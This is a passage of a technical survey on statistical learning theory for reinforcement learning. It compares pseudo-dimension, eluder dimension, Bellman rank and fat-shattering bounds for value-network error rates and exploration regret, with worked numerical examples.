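|---|---|---|
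| Balanced size W | n^(1/2) | n^(5/6) |
| W for a million records | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Each error term for a million records | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Data needed to halve the squared error | 4 times | 64 times |
| Records needed to bring each term to 0.001 | 1 million | 10^18 |

This growth with D is the curse of dimensionality. Only the ratio α/D matters, so a target with smoothness 10 in 20 dimensions is as easy as one with smoothness 2 in 4 dimensions.

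With a million records and D = 4, a network ten times too small or ten times too large has about five times the error of the balanced one. For D = 20, only the oversized network does worse. A network with 10,000 parameters has an error of 0.17, slightly below the balanced network's 0.2, but one with a million parameters has an error bound above 1, which is uninformative for values between 0 and 1. By the same formula, the value network with 4,545 parameters and four state variables suits a dataset of about 21 million records.

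### Why the formula gives growth and not a number

The table ignores the factor L log W. With L = 3, D = 4 and a million records, including this factor moves the balance from 1,000 parameters to about 250 and makes the error four times as large.

The constants in the approximation error are much worse. Wu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an explicit construction whose shallowest version has 260 layers for α = 2 and D = 4. Each layer needs about 7 billion units before the guaranteed error is smaller than the error from predicting zero everywhere.

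Their construction shows that the network's shape hardly matters for the rate. A network of width N and depth L has approximation error of order (NL)^(−2α/D), up to logarithms. Its number of parameters W is about N²L, so WL is about (NL)². Both error terms therefore depend on the product NL. A deep, narrow network approximates the target more closely than a shallow one with the same number of parameters, but its pseudo-dimension is larger by a matching amount.

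A learner can choose the network size for one regression by training networks of several sizes on part of the data and keeping the one with the smallest error on the rest. This does not require knowing α or D. By the bound for finite classes, choosing among ten sizes with m held-out records adds an error of order log(10)/m. Choosing a size is harder in fitted Q-iteration, because the targets change from round to round and the best size may change with them.

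### Data near a low-dimensional set

Wu and colleagues study a pessimistic learner with one ReLU network for the policy and another for the value function. They balance the approximation error W^(−α/D) against √(WL log W / n). These are the square roots of the two terms above, so the balanced W is the same. For α ≥ 1, the bound on the learner's loss, meaning its gap to the best policy under the pessimistic objective, scales like n^(−α/(2α+D)) plus a constant times √ε, where ε is the squared Bellman error allowed in a candidate value function. The second term shrinks as fast as the first only if ε shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2α/(2α+D)). The constants depend on how well the data cover the learned policy. Wu and colleagues call the decrease in error exponential, but the bound is a power of n.

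For image inputs, this rate is too slow to be useful. A picture of a cart and pole with 84 by 84 pixels has D = 7,056, so for α = 2, halving the squared error would require 2^1765 times as much data. But if only the position of the cart and the angle of the pole vary, all the pictures lie on a two-dimensional surface. Most of the small cubes then contain no pictures, and the network doesn't need to be accurate there.

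Wu and colleagues measure this with the Minkowski dimension. A set has Minkowski dimension d if the number of balls of radius r needed to cover it grows like r^(−d) as r shrinks. Their theorem replaces D in the exponent with a number d_K of order d/λ², where λ can be any number between 0 and 1. Mapping the data into a space of dimension d_K may shrink distances by a factor of √(1 − λ), which makes the target rougher in the new space and multiplies the bound by (1 − λ)^(−α/2). With λ² = 1/2, d = 2 and a hidden constant of 1, d_K would be 4 and the extra factor 3.4, so the pictures would be about as hard to learn from as four ordinary state variables. The bound also contains a factor of √D, which is 84 here.

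Tiny perturbations of the data can break the condition, because the definition concerns arbitrarily small balls. Independent noise in every pixel gives the set of pictures its full dimension of 7,056, even if the noise is too faint to see. The theorem covers only data that lie exactly on a low-dimensional set.

### Targets built from simple parts

The exponent also improves if the target is a composition of functions that each depend on few variables. Wu and colleagues show that D in the exponent then becomes the largest number of variables that any one of these functions takes. For example, suppose a value function of 20 variables is a sum of ten smooth functions of two variables each. In their own additive example, Wu and colleagues count the final sum as a function of all its terms, which would make this number 10. But their definition allows a linear map to compute the sum, so the number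 is 2. For α = 2, halving the squared error then takes 2.8 times as much data instead of 64 times.

Smoothness combines less favourably. A part of the composition with smoothness below 1 lowers the smoothness of everything that feeds into it. For instance, the square root has smoothness 1/2 near zero, so applying it to a part with smoothness 1 gives a composition with smoothness 1/2.

The value function must also have this structure, and it may not even when the reward does. If a robot's reward is a sum over its joints, the value of a policy is also a sum over joints when each joint moves independently and the policy controls each one separately. If the movement of one joint affects another, the value function generally has terms that depend on both joints' variables.

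Other conditions on Q⋆ reduce the effect of dimension as well. Chen and colleagues list two:

- If Q⋆ has mixed smoothness α, which controls derivatives taken in several coordinates at once, the squared error falls like n^(−2α/(2α+1)) in every dimension.
- If Q⋆ satisfies a spectral Barron condition, which limits its high-frequency content, the squared error falls like n^(−(D+2)/(2D+2)). For D = 20, halving it takes 3.8 times as much data.

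The constants in both cases can still grow quickly with D.

The time structure of a task can help too. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (Lee, Cristello Sarteau and Kosorok, 2026) fits a separate Q-function for each stage of a repeating cycle, such as managing type 1 diabetes in the morning, later in the day and overnight. It finds that the hardest stage determines the rate. If a method treats the whole cycle as one decision, its rate depends on the combined dimension of all the stages. With four stages of five variables each, a million records and α = 2, the standard formula gives an error term of 0.1 for the combined problem and 0.004 for a single stage with a quarter of the records.

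### Rates for value networks proved in 2026

*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole distribution of a policy's return, not just its average. The network takes a quantile level between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return. For width N and depth L, the estimation error has a fast rate of order N²L² log(N²L) · log n / n, where the factor N²L² log(N²L) has the form of the pseudo-dimension bound of Bartlett and colleagues. A first version of the proof uses Rademacher complexity and gives only the slow rate. The fast rate requires the quantile loss to behave like a squared loss near the true quantiles. This holds if the density of the outcomes there is bounded and not close to zero, which excludes returns that take only a few values, such as win or lose.

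Kuang and colleagues are nearly right to conclude that estimating the full distribution takes no more data than estimating the average. Their rate has the standard form, but the quantile level adds one to the dimension. If the state and action have four coordinates in total, the regression has five dimensions, and for α = 2, halving the squared error takes 4.8 times as much data instead of 4.

In their bound, a higher dimension also increases the data needed to offset other factors. The bound multiplies the regression error by (1 − γ)^(−3/2), which is about 32 for γ = 0.9. Canceling a factor of 32 takes 32^(2+D/α) times as much data. For α = 2, that is about a million times as much for D = 4 and about 10^18 times as much for D = 20.

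Chen and colleagues estimate Q⋆ without assuming Bellman completeness. Minimising the Bellman error directly usually requires two independent next states per record. Chen and colleagues train diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise, to imitate the reward and the next state, so the learner can generate as many next states as it needs. The network class therefore only has to contain a function close to Q⋆, and its images under the Bellman operator no longer matter.

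The proof bounds the size of the weights, covers the class of networks uniformly over all inputs, and applies the offset Rademacher complexity instead of the pseudo-dimension. This complexity subtracts a multiple of the squared loss from the randomly signed average, so functions with a large loss count for less, which gives the fast rate. The network has about n^(D/(2α+D)) nonzero weights, the same size as before. With enough data for the diffusion models, the squared Bellman error falls like n^(−2α/(2α+D)).

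But the diffusion models need more data than the value network. The density of the next state depends on the state, the action and the next state, so with three state coordinates and one action coordinate it has seven dimensions instead of four. If all the data come from one budget of n records, the squared error falls only as n^(−4/11) for α = 2, compared with n^(−1/2) for the value network alone. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the value network's exponent, but leave open whether any method reaches it without completeness. The computation is also heavy, since the proof requires at least n generated next states per record, or 10^12 in total for a million records.

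Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, treat actions that are entire functions, such as a map of radiation intensity or a robot's movement over time. Such actions have infinitely many coordinates, so the standard rate gives no useful bound. Their network reduces the action to a few scores, which are weighted averages with learned weights, and feeds these to an ordinary network. With finitely many states, one score and smoothness 1, the policy's loss, measured against the best policy in a smooth class, falls like n^(−1/6). This exponent is half the 1/3 that the standard formula gives for root-mean-square error in one dimension, because the policy step controls the average loss over states, while the error-propagation bound depends on its mean square, and converting between them introduces a square root. For continuous states,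 they obtain n^(−1/14).

The analysis also limits how fast the fitted networks may change with the action. A finite pseudo-dimension provides no such limit, because it does not depend on the scale of the functions.

The table compares the four analyses by root error or policy loss. The last column uses α = 2, three state coordinates and one action coordinate, except in the row for Lin and colleagues, which uses their simplest case.

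| Analysis | Complexity measure | Error falls like | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | covering numbers on the sample | n^(−α/(2α+D)) | 16 times |
| Kuang and colleagues | Rademacher complexity, then a localised analysis | n^(−α/(2α+D+1)) | 23 times |
| Chen and colleagues, one data budget | covering numbers at all inputs | n^(−α/(2α+D+3)) | 45 times |
| Lin and colleagues, one score | covering numbers for the kernel version, Lipschitz limits for networks | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |

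The experiments in these papers do not test the recommended network sizes. For example, Kuang and colleagues used three layers of 64 units for the cart-and-pole task while they varied the number of records, n. The error fell roughly like a power of n, but according to the theory, the network should also grow with n.

### What training has to achieve

All of these rates assume that training finds the best-fitting network, or one close to it. Kuang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues assume exact minimisers in every round, and Wu and colleagues assume an exact solution of the pessimistic max-min problem. Chen and colleagues also assume an exact maximum over continuous actions. Lin and colleagues allow error in the policy search but assume it is bounded.

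The assumption enters the derivation above in the step from f̂ to f_W. If training stops at a network whose sample error is ζ above the minimum, the bound rises by 2ζ. For D = 4 and a million records, the two error terms total 0.002, ignoring constants, so ζ has to be below about 0.001 to keep the training error from dominating. This usually cannot be checked, because the smallest sample error that the architecture allows is unknown.

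Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, analyzes agents that estimate the value of each state with a network and choose actions using a model of the next state. Kolomeytsev proves that the policy's expected loss tends to zero if every round uses fresh data, the fit is close to the best one, and the agent computes the action values exactly. In practice, the agent trains by stochastic gradient descent on a buffer of past transitions. For this case, Kolomeytsev splits the error of each update into six parts: fitting, reuse of transitions, construction of the targets, the mix of data in the buffer, action selection and exploration. With a horizon of H steps, only errors from the last H − 1 updates affect the final policy once training has run for at least that many. The loss tends to zero if all six parts do, but Kolomeytsev leaves open whether gradient descent makes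 the fitting error shrink.

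## Does a small pseudo-dimension guarantee low regret during exploration?

The rates for value networks assume that the learner already has its data. An agent that learns online has to collect data by acting, and every poor action adds to its regret. The pseudo-dimension bounds how well a function fits data of a given kind, but it does not bound how long the agent takes to find the data it needs.

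### One paying action among N

Suppose an agent can choose among N actions. One always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0, but the agent does not know which one gives 1. The class contains N reward functions f₁, …, f_N, where fᵢ is 1 at action i and 0 elsewhere, so it contains the true function.

This class has pseudo-dimension 1. It shatters any single action with a threshold of 1/2, because one function is 1 there and another is 0. To shatter two actions, it would need a function above the thresholds at both. Each threshold has to lie between 0 and 1, so that function would have to equal 1 at both actions, and no fᵢ does.

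Yet finding the rewarded action takes on the order of N trials. Suppose each action is equally likely to be the rewarded one. Until the agent succeeds, it sees only zeros, which rule out the actions it has tried but don't show which of the others is rewarded. Whatever its strategy, the probability that it has found the rewarded action after k trials is at most k/N. The best strategy is to try actions without repeats, which takes (N + 1)/2 trials on average. With a million actions, that is about 500,000 trials, each with a regret of 1 except the last. If N is infinite, no finite number of trials is enough, although the pseudo-dimension is still 1.

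Regression is easy here because any two functions in the class differ at only two actions, so their mean squared distance under uniformly random actions is 2/N. With a million actions, a learner with no data can pick any function in the class and have a mean squared error of at most 0.000002. But the greedy policy for a wrong function still has a regret of 1, because it always picks the wrong action.

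Even with few actions, the problem remains if the task has many steps. Suppose an agent makes H left-or-right choices in a row, every sequence of choices leads to a different final outcome, and one of the 2^H outcomes gives a reward of 1. For each step, the class contains the Q-functions of all 2^H possible tasks. Each Q-function is 1 at the state-action pair on the way to the rewarded outcome and 0 elsewhere, so the class for each step again has pseudo-dimension 1. It also satisfies Bellman completeness. At the last step the Bellman operator returns the true reward, and at earlier steps it maps the function for an outcome to the function for the same outcome one step earlier. With H = 20, the agent still needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the reward.

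### Contextual bandits with few actions

A small pseudo-dimension is enough for low regret in contextual bandits with few actions. In each round of the online version, the agent sees a new context, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and picks one of K actions. As in the offline version, the class contains the true average reward f⋆.

Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, give an algorithm called FALCON+ that uses ordinary regression. It divides the rounds into epochs of growing length. At the start of each epoch it fits a function f̂ to the data of the previous epoch. In every round of the new epoch it finds the action with the highest predicted reward, and gives every other action a the probability

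1 / (K + γ · gap(a)),

where gap(a) is how far the prediction for a falls below the highest one. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest prediction. The parameter γ grows as the regression becomes more accurate. For predictions of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 and γ = 100, the probabilities are about 0.884, 0.071, 0.029 and 0.016. At γ = 1,000, the first rises to 0.985.

The rule keeps exploration cheap, because an action's probability times its gap is always below 1/γ. The predicted cost of exploring is therefore below K/γ per round. The rule also produces data that cover every policy as well as the policy deserves. Let g(π) be the average gap of the actions that π picks, and let e be the root-mean-square error of the next regression on the data the rule collects. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated value of π is at most

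e · √(K + γ · g(π)).

Simchi-Levi and Xu set γ = √K/(2e), which makes the error at most K/(2γ) + g(π)/4. The estimate is accurate for a policy with a small predicted gap g(π) and may be poor for one with a large gap. But the bound grows only a quarter as fast as the gap, so a good policy cannot keep a large predicted gap. An induction over the epochs shows that the average regret per round is of order K/γ, which is 2e√K.

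Nguyen-Tang and Arora combine this result with the pseudo-dimension. If the reward functions for each action have pseudo-dimension at most d, the joint class on pairs of context and action has pseudo-dimension at most Kd, because the part of a shattered set that belongs to one action is itself shattered. At the fast rate, e² is of order Kd/m after m rounds, up to a logarithm, and the average regret is of order

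K√(d/m).

With four actions, d = 10 and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 0.013 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume that the closure of the class is convex, but the fast rate needs only realizability, so the result extends to network classes that contain f⋆.

If a single class for all actions has pseudo-dimension d, the same argument gives √(Kd/m). In the example with one rewarding action, this is √(N/m), which correctly falls below 1 only after N rounds.

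For a finite class, Simchi-Levi and Xu's FALCON has total regret of order √(KT log|F|) after T rounds, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant or a very slowly growing factor. Earlier regression-based methods either took time proportional to |F| or could have regret that grows almost linearly with T. RegCB, one of these methods, relies on confidence intervals for the reward in each context. These intervals may not shrink for a general class, because regression guarantees then hold only on average over the contexts. FALCON+ needs only the average guarantee. It also needs few regressions. A million rounds take 20 epochs if the epochs double in length, and five are enough if the agent knows the number of rounds in advance.

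If the function class does not contain f⋆ but some function in it is within ε of f⋆ everywhere, the average regret rises by a term of order ε√K that more rounds do not reduce. For networks whose size grows with the data at the optimal rate, the average regret falls like T^(−α/(2α+D)), where D is now the number of context variables. For α = 2 and D = 4, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. Simchi-Levi and Xu use a weaker published bound for ReLU networks, which gives a rate of T^(−α/(2α+2D)). With that rate, the same halving takes 64 times as many rounds.

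### Why the contexts must be independent

FALCON+ relies on new contexts resembling old ones. A threshold problem with two actions shows what happens when they don't. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives a reward of 1 if the context x, a number between 0 and 1, is at least t, and 0 otherwise. The agent does not know t. The class of possible reward functions has pseudo-dimension 1.

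If the contexts are independent and uniform, the agent can take the risky action whenever its earlier observations don't determine the outcome. The interval around t where the outcome is unknown then shrinks quickly, and for a uniformly random t the expected regret after 1,000 rounds is about 3.2.

Now suppose the first context is 1/2, and each later one is the midpoint of the half that contains t. Whatever has happened in earlier rounds, the new context is equally likely to lie above or below t. Either action earns 1/2 per round on average, while an agent who knows t earns 3/4. The expected regret therefore grows by 1/4 per round, reaching 250 after 1,000 rounds.

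In 2020, Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin published an algorithm that allows arbitrary contexts and chooses actions by nearly the same rule as FALCON+. It needs a regression method that predicts well on every possible sequence of contexts, but no such method exists for thresholds, as the midpoint sequence shows.

### Adding a fixed dataset

An agent may also start with n records from some behaviour policy and then interact for m rounds. For contextual bandits, Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that when the best policy has transfer exponent ρ ≥ 1 and transfer factor C, the worst-case loss of the final policy is at least of order

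min{ (Cd/n)^(1/(2ρ)), √(d/m) }.

The first term is the offline lower bound and the second is the online one. The proof reuses the hard problem from the offline bound, in which the learner needs enough trials of a risky action in each of d contexts. The trials come from both the records and the interaction, and the total is at most twice the larger of the two numbers. Combining both sources therefore improves on the better one by at most a constant factor in the worst case.

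With the numbers from the offline example (n = 400,000, d = 10 and C = 4), the interaction term matches the offline term after 100,000 rounds if ρ = 1 and after 1,000 rounds if ρ = 2.

In practice the agent does not know ρ or C, so it cannot tell which source is better. The algorithm of Nguyen-Tang and Arora trains one policy on the records and another with FALCON+ during the first half of the interaction. It spends the second half choosing between them with EXP4, a standard method for learning which of several given policies earns the most. The resulting loss is of order

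1/√m + min{ (CKd/n)^(1/(2ρ)), K√(d/m) },

up to logarithms. The first term is the cost of the choice, which does not depend on d because there are only two candidates.

A nearly correct Q-function from earlier training may not help either. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, study H-step tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. They give the agent a Q-function that is within ζH of Q⋆ at every state and action. In the worst case, any algorithm still needs on the order of H³d²/ε² episodes to reach an average regret of ε, as many as without the Q-function.

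The theorem applies only when ε is below a constant times ζH, that is, when the agent wants more accuracy than the given function offers. The example with N actions makes this plausible, because if the rewarded action gives ζ instead of 1, a function that is zero everywhere is within ζ of the true values but doesn't help find that action. Li and Zhang show that the given Q-function does reduce the number of episodes needed if, at each state and action, it is either exactly right or wrong by at least a fixed amount. Their algorithm uses the online data to decide where to trust it.

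### The eluder dimension

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced a measure in 2013 that captures the difficulty of the example with N actions. Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, define it as follows. Let z₁, …, zₙ be state-action pairs that the agent has already observed. A new pair z is ε-dependent on them if any two functions f and f′ in F with

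√( Σ (f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also differ by at most ε at z. Otherwise z is ε-independent, which means that two functions can agree on the past and still disagree at z. The ε-eluder dimension of F is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every pair is ε′-independent of the pairs before it.

In the example with N actions, suppose we try them in order. After k actions, the functions f_{k+1} and f_{k+2} are both zero on every action tried, but they differ by 1 at action k + 1. Action k + 1 is therefore independent of the earlier ones as long as f_{k+2} exists, which is true up to action N − 1. The last action is dependent, because any two different functions already differ at one of the first N − 1. The same holds in any order, so the eluder dimension is N − 1 for every ε below 1.

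The eluder dimension of threshold functions is infinite. On a decreasing sequence of points, two thresholds can lie below all the earlier points but on opposite sides of the next one, so their functions agree on every earlier point and disagree on the next. For any class of yes/no functions, the eluder dimension at ε < 1 is at least the VC dimension, because for each point in a shattered set, the class contains two functions that agree on the earlier points and disagree on that one.

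Wang and colleagues list upper bounds on the eluder dimension: the number of state-action pairs for any class, order d log(1/ε) for linear functions of d features, and order d² log(1/ε) for quadratic functions of those features.

### From the eluder dimension to a regret bound

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues is a form of fitted value iteration with optimism. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step, fitting a function f̂ by least squares to all transitions collected so far. It then adds a bonus to f̂(s, a), equal to the largest difference at (s, a) between any two functions that fit the data nearly as well as f̂. The agent acts greedily on the sum, so it visits state-action pairs whose estimated value is high or uncertain.

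If the true function is among those that fit the data well, the estimates are never too low, and the regret is at most about the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path. Bounding this sum requires both the covering number and the eluder dimension. The covering number determines the radius β, in squared distance on the data, of the set of functions that fit well. The eluder dimension limits how often the bonus can be large.

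Suppose the bonus at a new pair exceeds ε. Then two functions in the set differ by more than ε there, although their total squared distance on the past data is at most 4β. If the new pair were ε-dependent on k separate groups of past pairs, each group would add more than ε² to that distance, so k must be below 4β/ε². But a long enough sequence always contains a pair that depends on many separate groups. The number of bonuses above ε is therefore at most

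(4β/ε² + 1) · (eluder dimension).

Summed over all sizes of ε, this gives a regret of order √T. For bandits, Russo and Van Roy obtained the square root of T times the eluder dimension times the logarithm of the covering number. For tasks with H steps and T steps of interaction in total, the bound of Wang and colleagues is of order

H · dim_E · √( log N(F) · log N(S × A) · T ),

up to logarithms, where dim_E is the eluder dimension and N(F) and N(S × A) are covering numbers of the function class and of the state-action pairs. For linear functions it becomes d²H√T. With d = H = 10, bringing the average regret per episode down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible reward, takes about ten million episodes even without constants and logarithms.

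The pseudo-dimension does not appear in this bound, and it cannot replace N(F). The agent chooses where to collect data, so the data have no fixed distribution, and a cover must therefore contain, for each function in F, one that is close to it at all state-action pairs. Threshold functions have pseudo-dimension 1, but any such cover of them with radius below 1/2 is infinite.

Wang and colleagues also assume that F contains r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] for every function V with values between 0 and H. This is much stronger than Bellman completeness, which requires it only for the V that come from F. In the task with 20 left-or-right choices, the 524,288 state-action pairs of step 19 all lead to different states. V can therefore be chosen to produce any pattern of high and low values on these pairs, so a class that meets the assumption has a pseudo-dimension of at least 524,288.

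### A single ReLU unit

Neural networks can have a huge eluder dimension even when their pseudo-dimension is tiny. Place N actions at equal distances on a circle of radius 1 and consider the functions

c · max(0, w·x − cos(2π/N)),

where w is one of the N points. The expression inside the maximum is positive only at x = w, so with the right c the function is 1 at one action and 0 at all others. This is the example with one paying action again, and a single ReLU unit with two inputs computes it. The pseudo-dimension is at most 3, because affine functions of two variables have pseudo-dimension 3 and the ReLU does not raise it. The eluder dimension is N − 1 for any N. For N = 1,000, the factor c is about 50,700, so the unit needs large weights.

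Limiting the weights does not solve the problem in higher dimensions. In 24 dimensions, the unit sphere has room for 196,560 points with any two at least 60 degrees apart. The functions max(0, w·x − 1/2), with w among these points, are 1/2 at w and 0 at all the others. Their pseudo-dimension is at most 24, but an agent choosing among these points needs about 98,000 trials on average to find the one with a nonzero reward. The number of points that can be placed this way grows exponentially with the dimension.

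Kefan Dong, Jiaqi Yang and Tengyu Ma (2021) and Gene Li, Pritish Kamath, Dylan Foster and Nathan Srebro (2022) proved exponential lower bounds on the eluder dimension of simple ReLU classes. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2022) cite such results in *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration* as a reason why regret bounds based on the eluder dimension explain little about deep networks.

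### Conditions on the environment

Other conditions restrict the environment and the function class together. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, by Nan Jiang and colleagues, introduces one such condition, the Bellman rank. Each step has a matrix with one row per policy and one column per candidate function. Each entry is the function's average Bellman error when the agent follows the policy up to that step and then takes the function's greedy action. The Bellman rank is the largest rank of these matrices.

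Suppose an agent walks through the three-cell corridor but sees only a camera image, and each image shows which cell it is in. There may be billions of images, but each entry of the Bellman error matrix is a sum of three terms, one per cell. Each term is the probability that the policy puts the agent in that cell times the value function's average error there. The Bellman rank is therefore at most 3, whereas in the task with H left-or-right choices it is at least 2^(H−1) − 1. The number of episodes that suffice for a good policy is polynomial in the Bellman rank, the horizon, the number of actions and the logarithm of the class size. For infinite classes, the pseudo-dimension of the value functions and the Natarajan dimension of the policies replace this logarithm.

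Coverability is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution can achieve. It is a property of the environment alone, and the agent does not need data from that distribution. For a given step, it equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy reaches the pair. A distribution proportional to these probabilities achieves this value, and no distribution can achieve a smaller one because its probabilities must add up to 1.

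In a contextual bandit with K actions, no policy reaches a pair (x, a) with probability greater than that of x, so the coverability is K regardless of the number of contexts. This is why FALCON+ works with large context spaces. When a few hidden states generate the many images, coverability is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions, which is 6 for the corridor.

| Problem | Pseudo-dimension | Eluder dimension | Coverability | Cost of learning |
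|---|---|---|---|---|
| N actions, one pays | 1 | N − 1 | N | order N trials |
| H left-or-right choices, one outcome pays | 1 at each step | 2^H − 1 at the last step | 2^H | order 2^H episodes |
| Thresholds, two actions, independent contexts | 1 | infinite | 2 | regret of about 3 in 1,000 rounds |
| N actions, reward w · a/N with unknown weight w | 1 | order log(1/ε) | N | one trial |

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, describe coverability as necessary and sufficient for efficient exploration. It is sufficient if the class is also Bellman complete and not too large. It cannot be necessary for every class, because in the last row one trial of action N reveals w and therefore the rewards of all actions.

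Ghosh and colleagues use the Bellman-eluder dimension, which combines Bellman rank and eluder dimension. It measures how long a sequence of policies can be if, for each new policy, some function has a large average Bellman error on the states visited, but had a small one under all earlier policies. Their agent looks for a policy that does well under the worst transition probabilities within a given distance of the true ones. Its regret, measured under these worst-case transitions, grows more slowly than the number of episodes and does not depend on the number of states or actions. The proof assumes that the worst case never leads to a state that the true environment cannot reach from the same state and action. Without this assumption, the agent may need exponentially many samples because it never sees the transitions that matter in the worst case.

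Low Bellman rank does not make the computation easy. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) study environments with a small number of hidden states behind rich observations. They cite a proof that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can explore all such environments using only ordinary regression for learning. In contextual bandits, however, FALCON+ needs only ordinary regression. Rohatgi and Foster prove that, under a mild condition, regression on pairs of observations is necessary and sufficient for exploration. If the agent can return to any observation it has already seen, regression on single observations is enough.

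### Random exploration with deep networks

Many deep reinforcement learning systems explore without bonuses. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. Liu and colleagues analyse this rule for agents that refit a ReLU-network value function before every episode. They assume that the Bellman operator maps every bounded function to one of smoothness α, and they measure the network class by its local Rademacher complexity.

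Their bound depends on a number κ between 1 and the horizon H, which is small when rewards give frequent guidance and equals H when they are rare. With D input variables and T episodes, the regret is of order T to the power

(ακ + (α + D)(κ + 2)) / ((2α + D)(κ + 2)),

ignoring other factors. For α = 2 and D = 4, the average regret per episode falls like T^(−1/6) when κ = 1, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. When κ = 10 it falls like T^(−1/24), and halving it takes about 17 million times as many.

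Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average regret tends to zero even in the worst case. But the bound contains the factor (A/ε)^(κ/2), where A is the number of actions, because an agent takes a particular sequence of κ actions by random exploration with probability (ε/A)^κ. So the bound is below the largest possible regret only if the number of episodes T exceeds A^κ. With two actions and κ = 20, that is over a million episodes, the same order of magnitude as in the task where only one of 2^20 outcomes gives a reward.

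Liu and colleagues assume that the Bellman operator always produces functions that networks with one hidden layer and limited weights approximate well. For such networks, they obtain an exponent of (2κ + 3)/(2κ + 4), which depends on κ but not on D.

The analysis treats transitions drawn from the agent's buffer of past experience as independent. Random draws weaken the dependence between consecutive steps but do not remove it, because the policies that produced later transitions were fitted to earlier ones. Liu and colleagues note that a well-known network for Atari games, with 512 units and 5 layers, fits their recommended width and depth. This is weak evidence, since their theorem shows only how width and depth should grow with T.

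## Why can classes with a huge or infinite pseudo-dimension still be learned?

Although an agent may need far more trials than a small pseudo-dimension suggests, a learner with suitable data may need far fewer records than a large one suggests. One reason is that the pseudo-dimension counts even tiny differences between functions. Another is that bounds based on it cover every function in the class, while training on a given dataset produces only one.

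### Non-decreasing functions

The class of all non-decreasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] has infinite pseudo-dimension. Take any m points x₁ < … < xₘ and the thresholds rᵢ = i/(m + 1), and let s = 1/(4(m + 1)). For any pattern of "above" and "below", let the function's value at xᵢ be rᵢ + s if the pattern has "above" there and rᵢ − s if it has "below". Neighbouring thresholds are 4s apart, so these values increase from point to point, and joining them with straight lines gives a non-decreasing function. The class therefore shatters sets of every size.

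The sample averages of non-decreasing functions still converge quickly, because such a function, like a clipped affine function, exceeds any given level on a half-line, everywhere or nowhere. So 185 records are again enough for every function's sample average to be within 0.1 of its true average, with 95% confidence.

Pollard's inequality also works here, because it uses covering numbers and not the pseudo-dimension. Only Haussler's step, which bounds the covering number using the pseudo-dimension, fails. If we divide the range into 40 equal intervals and move each value to the middle of its interval, no value changes by more than 0.0125, and only (m + 39 choose 39) non-decreasing lists of m rounded values exist. With this count, Pollard's inequality requires about 6.6 million records, which is far too many but finite.

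Such classes occur in reinforcement learning. If wear can grow without limit in Munos and Szepesvári's replacement problem, the Bellman operator maps every non-increasing function with values between −75 and 0 to another such function, because the value of keeping the product falls as wear rises and the value of replacing it doesn't depend on wear. The class of all these functions is therefore Bellman complete, and it contains the optimal value function. But its pseudo-dimension is infinite, so a bound that depends on the pseudo-dimension gives no information.

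### Counting only clear differences

The fat-shattering dimension ignores small differences between functions. At margin θ, it is the size of the largest set of points that can be given fixed thresholds so that, for every way of labeling the points "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least θ above the threshold at each point labeled "above" and at least θ below it at each point labeled "below". Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced it to learning theory in 1994.

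For non-decreasing functions it is easy to compute. Suppose the class shatters x₁ < … < x_d at margin θ. Some function is above at xᵢ and below at xᵢ₊₁, so

rᵢ + θ ≤ f(xᵢ) ≤ f(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ rᵢ₊₁ − θ.

Consecutive thresholds are therefore at least 2θ apart. The lowest is at least θ and the highest at most 1 − θ, so d is at most 1/(2θ). The thresholds θ, 3θ, 5θ and so on reach this limit, so the fat-shattering dimension is 1/(2θ), rounded down, which is 5 at margin 0.1 and 50 at margin 0.01.

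The pseudo-dimension is the supremum of the fat-shattering dimension over all margins θ (*Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada*, 2019). If the fat-shattering dimension grows without limit as θ shrinks, the pseudo-dimension is infinite. A finite pseudo-dimension bounds the fat-shattering dimension at every margin, which is more than learning requires.

In *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (1997), Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for functions with values in [0, 1], uniform convergence holds under every distribution exactly when the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin θ > 0.

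One direction can be proved by choosing a bad distribution. Suppose the class shatters arbitrarily large sets at margin θ, and we draw m records uniformly from a shattered set much larger than m. Some function in the class is at least θ above the thresholds at the sampled points and at least θ below them at all the others. When m is large, its sample average exceeds its true average by nearly 2θ. Increasing m does not help, because the class also shatters larger sets, and the same argument applies to them.

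For the other direction, Alon and colleagues round the functions to a grid of values and prove a version of the Sauer-Shelah lemma for functions with finitely many values. The logarithm of the covering number then grows at most like (log m)², which is slow enough for a proof like Pollard's.

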